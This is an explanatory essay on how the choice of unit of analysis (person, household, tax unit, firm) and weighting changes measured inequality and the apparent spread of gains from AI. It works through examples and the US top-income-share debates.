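# Choosing units of analysis when measuring who gains from advanced AI

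## What a unit of analysis is and how it changes the answer

In statistics on income and wealth, a unit of analysis is the kind of thing counted as one, such as a person, household, firm, occupation or country. The choice of unit affects any claim about who benefits from an economic change, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that makes some kinds of work more valuable may raise the pay of the people who do it, the profits of their employers and the national income of their countries. Anyone who wants to know whether such gains are widely shared has to choose a unit before counting who gained.

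Economists who study income met this problem long before AI and learned that it is several problems. A statement like "the richest tenth of households received a third of all income" depends on who supplied the data, who is assumed to share money, how households are ranked, and how much each household counts. People confuse these questions because "household" can be the answer to nearly all of them. UNU-WIDER's *World Income Inequality Database (WIID)* (2023), a United Nations University collection of more than 24,000 inequality observations from 201 economies, has separate fields for the sharing unit, the weight, the adjustment for household size and the kind of income. Its guide warns users not to compare observations with different statistical units without first correcting for the difference.

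### Four choices behind one figure

The collection unit is whatever the original records describe. Payroll records describe employees. Tax records describe tax units, meaning a single adult or a married couple, with any dependants, who file one return or would if they filed. Survey offices mostly work with households, but UNECE's *Canberra Group Handbook on Household Income Statistics* (2011), the United Nations standard in this field, advises them to ask each member about their own wages. Analysts can then combine the members' wages or keep them separate.

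It is easier to combine individual data into household totals than to split household totals between individuals. A joint tax return that gives one total for a couple's pay doesn't show which spouse got the raise. But combining individual data can also produce errors. Austria had income records for individuals and a population register for matching people to dwellings, yet by the estimate that UNECE cites, the matching still got about one household in five wrong and overcounted people living alone.

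The sharing unit is the group whose members the analyst assumes to pool their money. A household, for example, is the people who live at one address, and they may make up several tax units, as when an adult child moves back in. Nobody observes the pooling, and UNECE points out that any analysis that combines people's incomes assumes they share equally, while acknowledging that one member may spend most of the money. The OECD's handbook on distributional national accounts still defends using the household because, although individuals receive most of the income, each member generally has some claim on what the household has.

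The choice of unit can determine whether incomes appear to rise or fall. Equitable Growth's *Tax units versus households as measures of income* (2014) gives a hypothetical example. Three graduate students share a home and earn $25,000 each. Each then gets a $5,000 raise and moves into a separate home. Income per tax unit rises 20 percent, from $25,000 to $30,000, but income per household falls 60 percent, from $75,000 to $30,000, even though everyone earns more.

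The ranking variable is the quantity used to order units from poorest to richest. A family of five with $100,000 ranks above a single person with $50,000 by total household income, but below that person by income per head, which is $20,000 for the family. Equivalence scales, which allow for the savings of living together, give the family a figure between $20,000 and $100,000. Taxes can also change the order. UNECE notes that a household with one high earner will tend to pay more tax than one with several low earners and the same combined pay, so two households with equal incomes before tax may have unequal incomes after it.

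The year used to rank workers can also change who appears to gain from AI. Workers whose pay has just jumped rank higher by this year's pay than by last year's. An analyst may therefore report that the same raises went to the well paid when ranking workers by this year's pay, but to the middle when using last year's.

The weight is how much each unit counts in an average or a share. If every household counts once, a person in a household of four has a quarter of the influence of a person who lives alone. To give people equal influence, the analyst weights each household by its number of members. Survey statisticians also use "weight" for the number of households that one sampled household represents. If a survey picks one household in 600, each has a weight of 600, and a sampled household of three people represents 600 households and 1,800 people. Households can also be weighted by an equivalence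 scale, which *Inequality and welfare estimates using two alternative weighting schemes* (Bönke and Schröder, 2007) compares with weighting by headcount. Firms are usually weighted either equally or by number of employees.

Even specialists have confused the ranking variable with the weight. Danziger and Taussig (1978), in *The Income Unit and the Anatomy of Income Distribution*, complained that economists had argued at length over whether to use total income, income per head or something in between, but still counted each family once whichever they chose. That practice gives a member of a ten-person family one-tenth the weight of someone living alone. Danziger and Taussig asked colleagues about it, in what they admitted was not a random sample, and found none who would defend it.

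Changing only the weight changes the results. UNECE gives an example using Australian incomes for 2007–08, after tax and adjusted for household size. The households are ranked in the same order both times, but the poorest tenth ends at $286 a week when each household counts once and at $317 when each person counts once. The cutoff rises because the poorest households are smaller than average, so it takes more than a tenth of the households to include a tenth of the people.

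Since the choices are separate, analysts can combine them freely. *Distributional National Accounts Guidelines* (Chancel, Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard series of the World Inequality Database, a large international collection of income and wealth data. This series divides the income of each couple or household (the sharing unit) equally among its adults, then counts each adult (the unit of analysis) once.

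### The Gini coefficient and the top share

Two summary measures turn up in almost every dispute about inequality, and both need a unit before they mean anything.

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all units have the same income, to 1, when one unit has everything. Pick two units at random and note the gap between their incomes. The Gini coefficient is half the gap to expect on average, as a fraction of the mean income. In symbols, for n units with incomes y₁ to yₙ and mean income μ:

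G = (sum of |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²μ)

Take two people, one with $30,000 and one with $70,000, so that the mean is $50,000. There are four possible draws, because the same person can come up twice. Two of them give a gap of zero and two give a gap of $40,000, for an average of $20,000. That is 0.4 of the mean, and half of it is a Gini coefficient of 0.2. Doubling both incomes would leave the coefficient where it is. (In so small a group it cannot get near 1: if one of the two people had everything, the formula would give 0.5. The upper limit of 1 holds for large populations.)

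The definition refers to "units", and authors interpret the word differently. *Recent trends in income inequality* (2018) explains the coefficient by drawing two households at random, while *Global income inequality*, an encyclopedia entry, draws two individuals. The arithmetic is the same, but the two versions can give different coefficients for the same country and year.

A top share is the part of all income or wealth that goes to a top group, such as the richest 1 percent of units. Suppose one of ten people has an income of $300,000 and the other nine have $100,000 each. Total income is $1.2 million, so the top 10 percent share is 25 percent. If one of the nine lost $50,000 to another, the Gini coefficient would rise but the top share would stay at 25 percent, because it doesn't depend on how the nine divide their income.

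A top tenth is a tenth of whatever the analyst is counting. UNECE gives the example of a statement that the bottom 20 percent received 8 percent of total income. If the units are households, that group may contain noticeably more or less than 20 percent of the population. Chancel and colleagues mention a similar problem in older series on top incomes in France and the United States. Those series ranked tax units by total income without dividing a couple's income by two. This made married couples look richer than single people, and two-earner couples were probably overrepresented at the top.

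### Ten adults, seven households, three firms

A small invented economy illustrates all of this. It has ten adults and no children. Six of the adults live as three couples and four live alone, which makes seven households. One firm employs eight of the adults, and two other firms employ one each. Everyone earns $40,000. Then the large firm brings in an AI system and gives raises of $20,000 each to three of its workers, one from each couple. Nobody else's pay changes.

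How widely shared is the gain?

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults whose own pay rose | 3 of 10 | 30% | How many people earn more because of AI? |
| Households with at least one such adult | 3 of 7 | 43% | How many homes have more money coming in? |
| Firms that raised anyone's pay | 1 of 3 | 33% | How many employers have paid workers more? |
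| Adults who live in a gaining household | 6 of 10 | 60% | How many people could benefit, if couples share? |
| Adults who work at a gaining firm | 8 of 10 | 80% | How many people work where AI has raised someone's pay? |

All five figures are true, and all use the same definition of pay and the same survey, with no records missing. Yet one newspaper could accurately report that AI has raised pay at the workplaces of four workers in five, and another that seven workers in ten have had no raise from it.

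The 43 and 60 percent figures differ only in weight. The same three households gain in both, but each counts once in the lower figure and twice in the higher one, because two adults live there. The 33 and 80 percent figures also differ in weight, since the lower one counts each firm once and the higher one counts each employee once. The 30 and 60 percent figures are both out of ten adults, but they differ in sharing unit, because the higher one treats a raise for one partner as a gain for both.

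The two highest figures, 80 and 60 percent, are the easiest to misread. The 80 percent figure is a poor measure of how many people are better off, because five of the eight workers at the gaining firm got nothing. The 60 percent figure includes three partners whose pay did not change. Whether they are better off depends on how their households use the extra money, which payroll records cannot show.

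The figures also depend on how the people who gain are distributed across households and firms. If the three raises had gone to people who live alone, 30 percent of adults and 43 percent of households would still have gained, but the share of adults in a gaining household would have dropped from 60 to 30 percent. If one worker at each of the three firms had received a raise, 100 percent of firms would have counted as gaining, while still only three in ten people earned more. So a percentage of households or firms doesn't show what percentage of people gained unless one also knows who lives and works with whom.

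The choices that affect the number of gainers also affect how much the same raises change income inequality. Each row in the table below differs from the one above it in only one choice.

| Income measure and weight | Gini before | Gini after |
|---|---|---|
| Own pay, each adult counts once | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Household income split equally, each adult counts once | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Total household income, each adult counts once | 0.15 | 0.19 |
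| Total household income, each household counts once | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Splitting the raises within couples (a change of sharing unit) cuts the final coefficient from 0.09 to 0.05, because a $20,000 gap between three people and the rest becomes a $10,000 gap between six people and the rest. Ranking by total household income instead of split income (a change of ranking variable) increases it to 0.19, mostly because a couple has two pay packets and a single person has one, so households were unequal before anyone got a raise. Weighting by households instead of adults increases it slightly more, to 0.22. An analyst who saw only the 0.22 in the last row, without the 0.17 beside it, could easily blame AI for inequality that comes from living arrangements.

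The collection unit determines which rows an analyst can fill in. Payroll records and a list of who lives with whom are enough to fill in all four. If the data are joint tax returns that report one total per couple, the analyst can't fill in the top row or find that three adults in ten got a raise.

These choices have a sensible order. An analyst measuring the gains from AI first has to say which gain they mean and what they would accept as wide sharing. If the gain goes to people, the analyst then chooses between tax units, households and persons, adjusts for household size, and decides how to divide a gain within the household. If it goes to companies, the analyst decides whether to count firms or the people who work in them, then traces the profits to the people who receive them. Comparisons across borders need a rule for how much weight each country gets, and logs of AI use need separate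 treatment because they record conversations, not people. After that, it makes sense to set up a regular measurement or check someone else's.

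## Say which gain is meant and what "widely shared" would mean

In a policy briefing, the think tank Brookings (2026) asked whether productivity gains from AI will be "broadly distributed across firms and employees" or go to a few dominant companies and their shareholders. No single statistic could answer that, because firms, employees and shareholders are different units, and one person can be both an employee and, through a pension, a shareholder. The question also doesn't specify which gains to include or how widely they must be shared to count as "broadly distributed".

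### Where a gain first arrives

Brookings cites a field study in which a generative AI tool made customer support workers 15 percent more productive on average. That increase does not by itself make anyone richer. Workers gain income if their employer raises wages, and time if it lets them go home early. Customers gain if competitors force the employer to cut prices. If wages and prices stay the same, the employer's profit rises. Investors who expect higher profits may bid up its shares before any of this happens.

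Employers pay individual workers, so an analyst can count pay as a household gain only by assuming that the worker shares it. Profit goes to the firm, and the analyst needs to know who owns the firm to identify which people gain. A rise in asset value goes to whoever holds the asset, which could be one person, a couple or a pension fund, and it may add nothing to anyone's income until the holder sells.

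Cheaper or better goods reach the buyer. For rent, heating and most food, the household is the natural unit, because its members use these things together and spending surveys record them together. A free chatbot is different, since one member may use it every day and another never. Time saved at home also goes first to a person, the one who used to do the chore. (Estimates of time saved that come from chatbot logs start from conversations, which are another unit again.)

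Using AI is not itself a gain. Brookings cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which around 70 percent of firms used AI but about 90 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Time saved at home

Economists have measured AI's effects at work far more often than at home. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied effects at home using browsing records from Comscore, which tracks the home computers of US households that agree to take part. They compared the browsing of 42,886 households in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT's release, with that of the same households in 2024.

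Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because losing a job may lead someone both to take up ChatGPT and to start spending hours on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore needed a measure that predicts who adopts ChatGPT but shouldn't otherwise affect later browsing. They used the share of each household's 2021 browsing time spent on sites such as Wikipedia and Quizlet, where a chatbot could help with at least four of the five main activities.

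Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased time on leisure sites about 4.5-fold and left time on "productive" sites, such as search and education, unchanged. The records don't directly show any hours saved on chores, so they infer the saving from a model. When wet weather keeps people indoors and online, they spend more time on both kinds of site. Based on that pattern, the increase in leisure browsing should have come with a nearly threefold rise in productive browsing. Blank and colleagues attribute the absence of that rise to greater efficiency, and estimate the efficiency gain at 76 to 176 percent.

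That range deserves little weight. The standard errors allow for anything from a 10 percent rise in leisure browsing to an 18-fold one. The percentages are also a scaled version of the gain, because the model raises the efficiency ratio to a power below one. Reversing this step with the paper's formula makes households more than 20 times as efficient under every setting it reports, which is hard to believe. The increase in leisure browsing is better supported than any figure for productivity.

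The unit of analysis is also a problem, because each "household" in these data is one home computer. The data leave out phones and don't identify who was using the computer, so a teenager's homework and a parent's tax return count as the same household's activity. The study can't show which household member gained time.

### Prices that differ between rich and poor

Arvai and Mann (2023), in *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age*, asked whether digital technology had held down prices more for some households than for others. They estimated how much of the capital used to produce each of about 400 goods and services was digital, such as computers and software. They matched these estimates to what US households bought between 1996 and 2017.

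Digital content made up a 13 percent larger share of the richest households' purchases than of the poorest households', and prices rose more slowly for goods with a larger digital share. Over the whole period, prices rose about 6 percentage points more for the poorest households than for the richest. By a rough calculation, digital content accounts for almost half of that gap, though its link with inflation weakens when the analysis includes imports.

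Arvai and Mann then built a model of the US economy from 1960 to 2017 in which digital technology changes both incomes and prices. Incomes rose to about 235 percent of their 1960 level for the poorest tenth and to 242 percent for high-skill households, who made up the top 23 percent, so the two groups did almost equally well by income alone. Subtracting the extra income each group needed to cover its own price rises leaves a gain of 50 percent of initial income for the poorest tenth and 87 percent for high-skill households. People between the 40th and 77th percentiles gained little more than 10 percent. In the 2026 version of the paper, Arvai and Mann still conclude that price changes reduce income gains at the bottom and increase them at the top.

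These results concern computers and software, and AI may not follow the same pattern. But they show that an analyst who looks only at income can miss most of the difference between two groups. Arvai and Mann ranked households by total income without adjusting for household size, so some of the difference in what rich and poor households buy may come from how many people live in them.

Free services may favour poorer people. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) estimated what people gain from ten digital goods, including Google Search and WhatsApp, and found that the benefits went disproportionately to people on lower incomes. The sample was more than 39,000 Facebook users, according to ITIF's *Digital Goods Have Increased Total Consumer Welfare Across 13 Nations by Trillions* (2023), so it left out people who are not online. This finding is compatible with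 the earlier one because it is mainly about the value of well-known online services, most of them free, while the earlier one is mainly about the prices of things people pay for. AI could have both effects.

### Three meanings of "widely shared"

A "widely shared" gain may mean that many units gain something, that they receive roughly equal parts of the total, or that inequality is no higher afterwards than before. A gain can meet one of these definitions but not another, even when everyone accepts the same unit and data.

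Suppose five workers earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. An AI system makes their firm more productive, and the employer adds $20,000 to the wage bill. The table compares four ways to divide the increase. Its last column gives the absolute Gini, which is in dollars because it is not divided by mean income.

| How the employer divides $20,000 | Workers who gain | Best-paid worker's part of the gain | Gini coefficient (0.20 before) | Absolute Gini ($8,000 before) |
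|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent raise for everyone | 5 of 5 | 30% | 0.20 | $8,800 |
| $4,000 for everyone | 5 of 5 | 20% | 0.18 | $8,000 |
| $16,000 for the best paid, $1,000 for each of the others | 5 of 5 | 80% | 0.24 | $10,400 |
| All of it for the lowest paid | 1 of 5 | 0% | 0.13 | $5,600 |

An employer who gave $16,000 to the best-paid worker could truthfully say that AI had raised workers' pay overall. Giving the whole amount to the lowest-paid worker reduces inequality the most, but four workers in five get nothing. If everyone gets a 10 percent raise, all of them gain and the Gini coefficient doesn't change, but the best-paid worker's raise is three times as large as the lowest-paid worker's.

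Only the flat $4,000 counts as widely shared in all three senses. An equal payment to everyone cannot raise the Gini coefficient, as long as the analyst uses the same unit throughout. An equal payment per household could raise the Gini coefficient measured per person, because it gives less per person to larger households.

Development economists have had a similar problem with the term "pro-poor growth". *Asymptotic Distribution and Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Ratios of Quantile Functions* (2017), a statistics paper, applies both a "weak absolute" definition, under which growth is pro-poor if incomes rise at every level below the poverty line, and a relative definition, which requires the poor to do better than others. Growth can easily meet the first definition and fail the second.

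### Relative and absolute gains

The 10 percent raise leaves relative inequality unchanged but increases absolute inequality, because the gap between the highest and lowest pay grows from $40,000 to $44,000. Real disputes about inequality depend on which measure is used. *Global income inequality* reports that relative measures of inequality between countries, weighted by population, fell after 1990 while absolute measures rose substantially. It treats the choice between them as a matter of values, with no right answer.

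The distinction also affects how people read figures on AI use. Blank and colleagues found that the share of high-income households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer rose from 12.0 percent in late 2023 to 20.3 percent in late 2024, while the share of low-income households rose from 7.1 to 13.3 percent. They describe a widening divide, and the gap did grow from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points. But the ratio of the high-income share to the low-income share fell from 1.7 to 1.5, so someone else could report a narrowing from the same data. Publishing all four percentages lets readers check either claim.

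### Following people or comparing ranks

Suppose one worker earns $30,000 and another earns $70,000, and a year later their earnings have swapped. An analyst who compares ranks finds no change, because the lower-paid worker still earns $30,000 and the higher-paid worker still earns $70,000. An analyst who follows the same people over time finds that one worker's earnings rose 133 percent and the other's fell 57 percent.

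Berman and Bourguignon (2022), in *Evaluating the Distributive Incidence of Growth using Cross-Sections and Panels*, show that the two methods can give very different results. They used labour incomes from a survey that has followed US families since the late 1960s, covering four ten-year periods between 1968 and 2016. When they compared ranks, gains tended to rise with income in every period, but when they followed the same people, the largest percentage gains generally went to those who had started with the least.

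A formula from their paper explains how both can be true. It assumes that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve in both years. For people who start z standard deviations above the average, mean growth (in logs) is

growth = (change in average log income) + (ρσ₂ − σ₁) × z

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spread of log incomes in the first and last year, and ρ is the correlation between a person's log income in the two years. Comparing ranks amounts to setting ρ to 1. Suppose the spread rises from 0.70 to 0.77. If we compare ranks, the term in brackets is +0.07, so the top gains more. If people move up and down the income distribution enough that ρ is 0.6, the term becomes −0.24 and those who started at the top gain less, even though inequality has risen by the same amount.

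Some of this movement has little to do with the economy. Young workers start on low pay and climb, and people whose pay the survey understates in the first year will seem to get a raise later. When Berman and Bourguignon limited the sample to full-time workers aged 35 to 40, or averaged incomes over adjacent years, the advantage of those who started low shrank. So if the low-paid workers of 2022 had the fastest pay growth by 2026, that would not be evidence that AI helped them, because low-paid workers usually have the fastest growth. The analyst would need to compare them with similar workers less exposed to AI, or with an earlier period.

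Comparing pay at each rank is a good way to find out whether pay has become more unequal, and it needs only two surveys, which can cover different people. Following the same people over time works better for learning what happened to those whose jobs AI changed. Bourguignon (2011), in *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, argues that people's starting incomes should also count when judging whether growth made society better off.

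Following people matters most when some of them lose their jobs. *The Distributional Short-Term Impact of the COVID-19 Crisis on Wages* (Berman, 2020) reports that average weekly pay in the US private sector rose 5 percent between mid-March and mid-April 2020, from about $980 to $1,030, while almost 20 million jobs disappeared. Low-paid workers were the most likely to lose their jobs, which raised the average among those still employed. When the newly jobless are counted as earning zero, average pay fell 11 percent, to $865. If AI eliminates low-paid jobs, a survey of employed people could show rising pay for the same reason.

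Without individual records, Berman followed 14 industry sectors, assuming that everyone in a sector earned its average wage and that nobody who lost a job found one in another sector. An AI tracker without individual records could do the same with occupations, as long as it counts people under the occupation they had before AI arrived. Arvai and Mann compare manual workers in 2017 with those in 1960, and acknowledge that this misses anyone who changed occupation.

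| Question | Unit to count | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|
| Are people who held AI-exposed jobs better paid now? | Person, including those who lost their jobs | Same people |
| Has pay become more unequal? | Person in work | Ranks in each year |
| Has AI made living cheaper for the poor? | Household, weighted by its number of members | Same income group, at its own prices |
| Who benefits from free AI tools? | Person | Same people |
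| Who has more free time at home? | Person, or household if the data can't separate members | Same people or households |
| Which companies earn more? | Firm | Same firms, including those that closed |
| Who gained from rising share prices? | Person or household that ultimately owns the shares | Same owners |

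## Choose between tax units, households and persons

Tax records are the best source on the highest incomes in the United States, and they describe tax units. In 2003 the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez used them to estimate the share of income that the richest 1 percent of tax units received each year from 1913. Their series helped persuade many people that US inequality had risen dramatically since the 1970s. Other economists then counted persons or households instead and also changed the definition of income. They found a lower top share and a smaller rise. Both sides have published how much their choices affect their estimates, so we can work out how much of the disagreement comes from the unit.

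### How separations can raise the top share

In a hypothetical town made up of 500 married couples, each couple is one tax unit, so the top 1 percent is five units, or 10 adults. If the poorer 300 couples separate and everyone keeps their own income, the town has 200 couples and 600 single people, or 800 tax units, and the top 1 percent becomes eight units. All eight are couples, because the richest couples stayed together, so the top group grows from 10 adults to 16.

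A larger group receives more income. Suppose the ten richest couples have $1 million each and the other 490 have $100,000 each, for a total of $59 million. Before the separations, the top 1 percent receives $5 million, or 8.5 percent of the total. Afterwards it receives $8 million, or 13.6 percent, although nobody's income has changed.

If an analyst counts adults and assigns each spouse half of the couple's income, the top 1 percent consists of ten adults with 8.5 percent of the income, both before and after the separations. The tax-unit share rises only because poorer couples separate while the richest stay together. It would have stayed at 8.5 percent if all 500 couples had separated and divided their incomes evenly.

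Marriage rates on US tax returns similarly fell from 67 percent in 1960 to 37 percent in 2019, but only from 90 to 85 percent among the top 1 percent, according to *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter 2024). If a married return has two adults and any other return has one, the top 1 percent of tax units contained about 1.14 percent of adults in 1960 and 1.35 percent in 2019.

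Counting households solves only part of this problem. An unmarried couple living together are two tax units but one household, so a shift from marriage to cohabitation does not change the number of households. But partners who split up and move apart add a household. Auten and Splinter cite an estimate by the economist Jeff Larrimore that the uneven fall in marriage explains 23 percent of the increase in the Gini coefficient for household income between 1979 and 2007.

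Changes in tax law can also create tax units. A 1986 US reform cut the amount a dependant could earn without filing a return from $1,080 to $500. Within two years, the number of returns from dependants and people under 20 rose from about 8 million to 13 million. Unless analysts remove these returns, a student with a summer job looks like an independent adult living on almost nothing. Auten and Splinter removed them, along with returns from people living abroad, and improved the estimates for people who don't file. Together, these changes lowered the top 1 percent share for 2019 by 0.8 percentage points.

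### Three figures for one year

*Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (Auten and Splinter, 2019) compares three estimates of the share of pre-tax income that went to the richest 1 percent of Americans in 2014: 21.5 percent from Piketty and Saez, 16.7 percent from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), and 13.1 percent from Auten and Splinter.

Piketty and Saez rank tax units by the market income on their returns, such as wages, dividends and capital gains. The CBO combines tax returns with a Census Bureau survey to build households. It ranks people by household income adjusted for household size, and puts an equal number of people, including children, into each percentile. It uses the adjusted figure only for ranking, and calculates income shares from unadjusted dollars. It also includes income that Piketty and Saez leave out, such as Social Security pensions and employers' contributions to health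 insurance. Auten and Splinter also count people, but they distribute all of national income, much of which never appears on a tax return.

To explain the gaps, Auten and Splinter started from the Piketty and Saez method and changed one thing at a time until they reached the CBO's figure. Their reconstruction starts at 21.8 percent instead of 21.5 because they used individual returns, where Piketty and Saez used published summaries. The gap between 21.8 percent and the CBO's figure is 5.1 points.

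| Step from Piketty and Saez to the CBO | Top 1 percent share, 1979 | Top 1 percent share, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 9.9% | 21.8% |
| Group by persons, rank by size-adjusted income, correct the sample | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Add Social Security, Medicare and similar benefits | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Add employers' health insurance contributions | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Add corporate income taxes | +0.8 | +0.9 |
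| Add payroll and other taxes | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Add retirement contributions and make other corrections | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| CBO figure | 9.0% | 16.7% |

The choice of unit accounts for 2.8 points of the 5.1-point gap in 2014, or more than half. It has much less effect on the trend. If we change only the unit, the top share rises from 9.0 percent in 1979 to 19.0 percent in 2014, an increase of 10.0 points, compared with 11.9 by the original method. So marriage and household size explain much of why Piketty and Saez's figure is higher than the CBO's, but only about a sixth of the rise they found.

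The 2.8 points reflect both the change of unit and the removal of filers under 20, which happens in the same step. Auten and Splinter also acknowledge that making the changes in a different order could give each a different effect. But they cite a similar estimate from another team, which used a survey of household finances and found that replacing tax units with families lowered the top share for 2010 by 2.4 points.

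Their 2024 paper separates two effects. For 2019, grouping by persons instead of tax units lowers the top share by 2.9 points, while ranking by size-adjusted income raises it by 1.3. The second change replaces some large families in the top 1 percent with smaller units that have more income per person. Because the new units contain fewer people, more of them fit into the group, which raises its total income. The net reduction is 1.6 points, so quoting only the 2.9 points makes the choice of unit look nearly twice as important as it is.

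The same two changes lower the 1979 share by 0.8 points, so they reduce its growth between 1979 and 2019 by only 0.8 points. Over that period, the top 1 percent share of market income on tax returns, without capital gains, rose by 9.9 points. The top 1 percent share rose by 4.4 points under Auten and Splinter's full method, so most of the 5.5-point difference must come from something other than the unit.

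Both the CBO and Auten and Splinter count persons and rank them by size-adjusted income, but their 2014 figures are 3.6 points apart. About half of that gap comes from the choice between counting capital gains when owners sell and counting company profits when firms retain them.

### A dispute that the unit doesn't explain

Piketty and Saez have moved away from tax units. In 2018, they and Gabriel Zucman published a new series that distributes all national income among adults and divides a married couple's income equally. The top share in this series rose from 11.2 percent in 1979 to 20.2 percent in 2014. In Auten and Splinter's 2024 paper, it rose from 9.4 to 14.2 percent over the same years.

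Auten and Splinter tested how much each difference in method contributes to the 6.0-point gap in 2014. The largest contributions came from income not reported to tax authorities (2.0 points) and retirement income (1.0 point). The difference in units contributed 0.1 points. One team counts children and adjusts for family size while the other counts only adults, but both methods stop the fall in marriage from enlarging the top group.

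The remaining disagreement is mainly about income that doesn't appear on tax returns. Returns cover only about 60 percent of US national income, so each team has to estimate who receives the rest. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* notes that neither side disputes that the income reported on returns has become more concentrated. Piketty, Saez and Zucman generally assume that the missing income follows a similar pattern, while Auten and Splinter spread much of it more evenly.

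In *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment on Auten and Splinter's paper of the same main title, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) traced part of the gap to a mistake in that paper's computer code. US tax law lets partnerships write off equipment and other assets faster than they wear out. In 2019 partnerships deducted $589 billion for wear on these assets, but the national accounts put the true cost at $178 billion. The other $411 billion was real but untaxed income, which has to be assigned to someone in the statistics. Auten and Splinter's code assigned most of it to sole proprietors, such as self-employed drivers and farmers. The top 1 percent receive about 15 percent of the taxable income of sole proprietorships and 80 percent of the taxable income of partnerships, so the mistake lowers their estimated share of income.

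By this account, correcting the mistake adds 1.3 points to the rise in the top share between 1979 and 2019. Piketty and colleagues list five more changes to the pre-tax estimates, and describe some of them as replacing questionable assumptions rather than fixing errors. All six changes together, none of which concerns the unit, increase the rise in Auten and Splinter's series from 4.4 to 7.7 points, close to the 8.3 points in Piketty and colleagues' own series.

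Two outside economists, Iselin and Reck (2024), examined the largest item, unreported income. According to their *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, random audits detect only about a third of the estimated total. Auten and Splinter assume that the undetected income belongs to the same income groups as the detected income. Iselin and Reck consider this unrealistic, because random audits don't systematically examine partnerships and similar businesses, which provide about a third of the top 1 percent's income. They estimate that the assumption reduces the growth in the top share between 1962 and 2014 by 0.46 points.

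Iselin and Reck also doubt the method of Piketty, Saez and Zucman. When they gave the top 1 percent the same share of each type of unreported income as it has of that type of reported income, this added 0.52 points to the growth. Piketty, Saez and Zucman's method adds about 0.6 points more, and Iselin and Reck suspect that some of this is an artefact of how the method reorders people after assigning them hidden income. The partnership mistake looks real, and Iselin and Reck also call it an apparent error, though Zucman had pointed it out to them. On unreported income, the truth may well lie between the two teams' estimates.

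If the gains from AI go to owners of private businesses, estimates of its effect on top incomes will miss the income that goes unreported, and switching from tax units to persons will not fix this.

### Did middle incomes grow by 3 percent or 37?

The choice of unit also affects results for the middle of the distribution. In *A "Second Opinion" on the Economic Health of the American Middle Class*, Burkhauser, Larrimore and Simon (2011) measured how much median income (the income of the unit in the middle of the ranking) grew between 1979 and 2007, after inflation. Using the same Census Bureau survey, they found growth ranging from 3.2 to 36.7 percent, depending on how they defined income and whose income they counted. Their essay for the Russell Sage Foundation, *Getting the Question Right in Debates about Changes in Income*, gives all the steps.

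| Median income measure | Change from the row above | Growth, 1979–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Market income of tax units | | 3.2% |
| Household income with cash benefits | Households replace tax units, and cash benefits count as income | 15.2% |
| The same, adjusted for household size | Each person counts once, at size-adjusted income | 23.6% |
| The same, after tax | Taxes come off, and a tax credit for low-paid workers goes on | 29.3% |
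| The same, with health insurance | Insurance from employers and government counts as income | 36.7% |

The second row changes the unit and also adds cash benefits, so the increase from 3.2 to 15.2 percent can't all be attributed to the unit. The third row adds 8.4 points by adjusting for household size and counting persons, which are unit choices in a broad sense. If both changes in the second row raised growth, unit choices account for between 8.4 and 20.4 of the 33.5 points between the first row and the last. Taxes and health insurance account for 13.1, and cash benefits for the rest.

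*Income Growth and its Distribution from Eisenhower to Obama* (Elwell, Corinth and Burkhauser, 2019) provides a comparison that isolates the choice of unit. The market income of the median tax unit was lower in 1989 than in 1979, but the size-adjusted household market income of the median person rose over the same decade. Both measures exclude taxes and benefits, so government payments can't explain the difference.

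Elwell and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, the average household came to contain more tax units, so household income grew faster than income per tax unit. This counts as a gain only if the tax units in a home share their money, which three housemates may not do. Second, the average household came to contain fewer people, so each dollar of household income supported fewer people. Some of the growth in the household measure therefore reflects smaller households, not higher earnings.

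CBO data make the opposite comparison, in which the unit stays the same and the definition of income changes. According to HuffPost, median income in these data grew 35 percent between 1979 and 2007 with taxes, benefits and health insurance included, and 19 percent without taxes and benefits. So government policy accounts for a large part of the growth even when the household is the sharing unit throughout. (The 19 percent isn't directly comparable with the 3.2 percent for tax units, because the CBO also uses a broader definition of market income.)

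The economists Smeeding and Garfinkel replied to the Russell Sage essay in *A Response to Burkhauser, Larrimore, and Simon*. They accepted the adjustments for family size, taxes and benefits, but objected to adding health insurance while leaving out other benefits such as employers' pension contributions and school lunches. Insurance is worth roughly the same amount to each family, so it raises low incomes by a larger percentage than high ones. In the longer paper, counting it added 11.4 points to growth for the bottom fifth and 3.4 for the top fifth.

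Their main complaint was that the essay looked only at the middle. In the CBO figures they used, the average income of the middle fifth grew 25.4 percent, or about $400 a year, while that of the top fifth grew 95 percent. Each of the four lower fifths received a smaller share of all income in 2007 than in 1979, which is compatible with a rising median. Burkhauser and his co-authors had themselves found that inequality rose after 1979, as The Cornell Daily Sun (2012) reported.

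Their rejoinder, *Getting the Question Right in Debates over Income Inequality*, gives results for the bottom fifth, where the definition matters even more. The group's income fell 33 percent when measured as the market income of tax units, but rose 15 percent when measured as size-adjusted household income after taxes and cash benefits. With public health insurance included, the increase was 26.4 percent. The 33 percent figure is fragile, however. Elwell and colleagues warn that many tax units at the bottom have no work and very little market income, so a small dollar change can be a large percentage change.

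*Middle class better off than previously thought* (Kacapyr, 2012) reports that when Burkhauser was asked which figure for the median was right, he said both were, depending on the question. That is true, but the 3.2 percent figure is a poor guide to living standards. It describes what the middle tax return would show before any help from government, treats an unmarried couple living together as two separate units, and leaves out most taxes and government benefits.

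### The units in official US figures

To tell whether AI has changed the income distribution, an analyst needs a baseline from before AI spread, but the main official US series don't all use the same unit.

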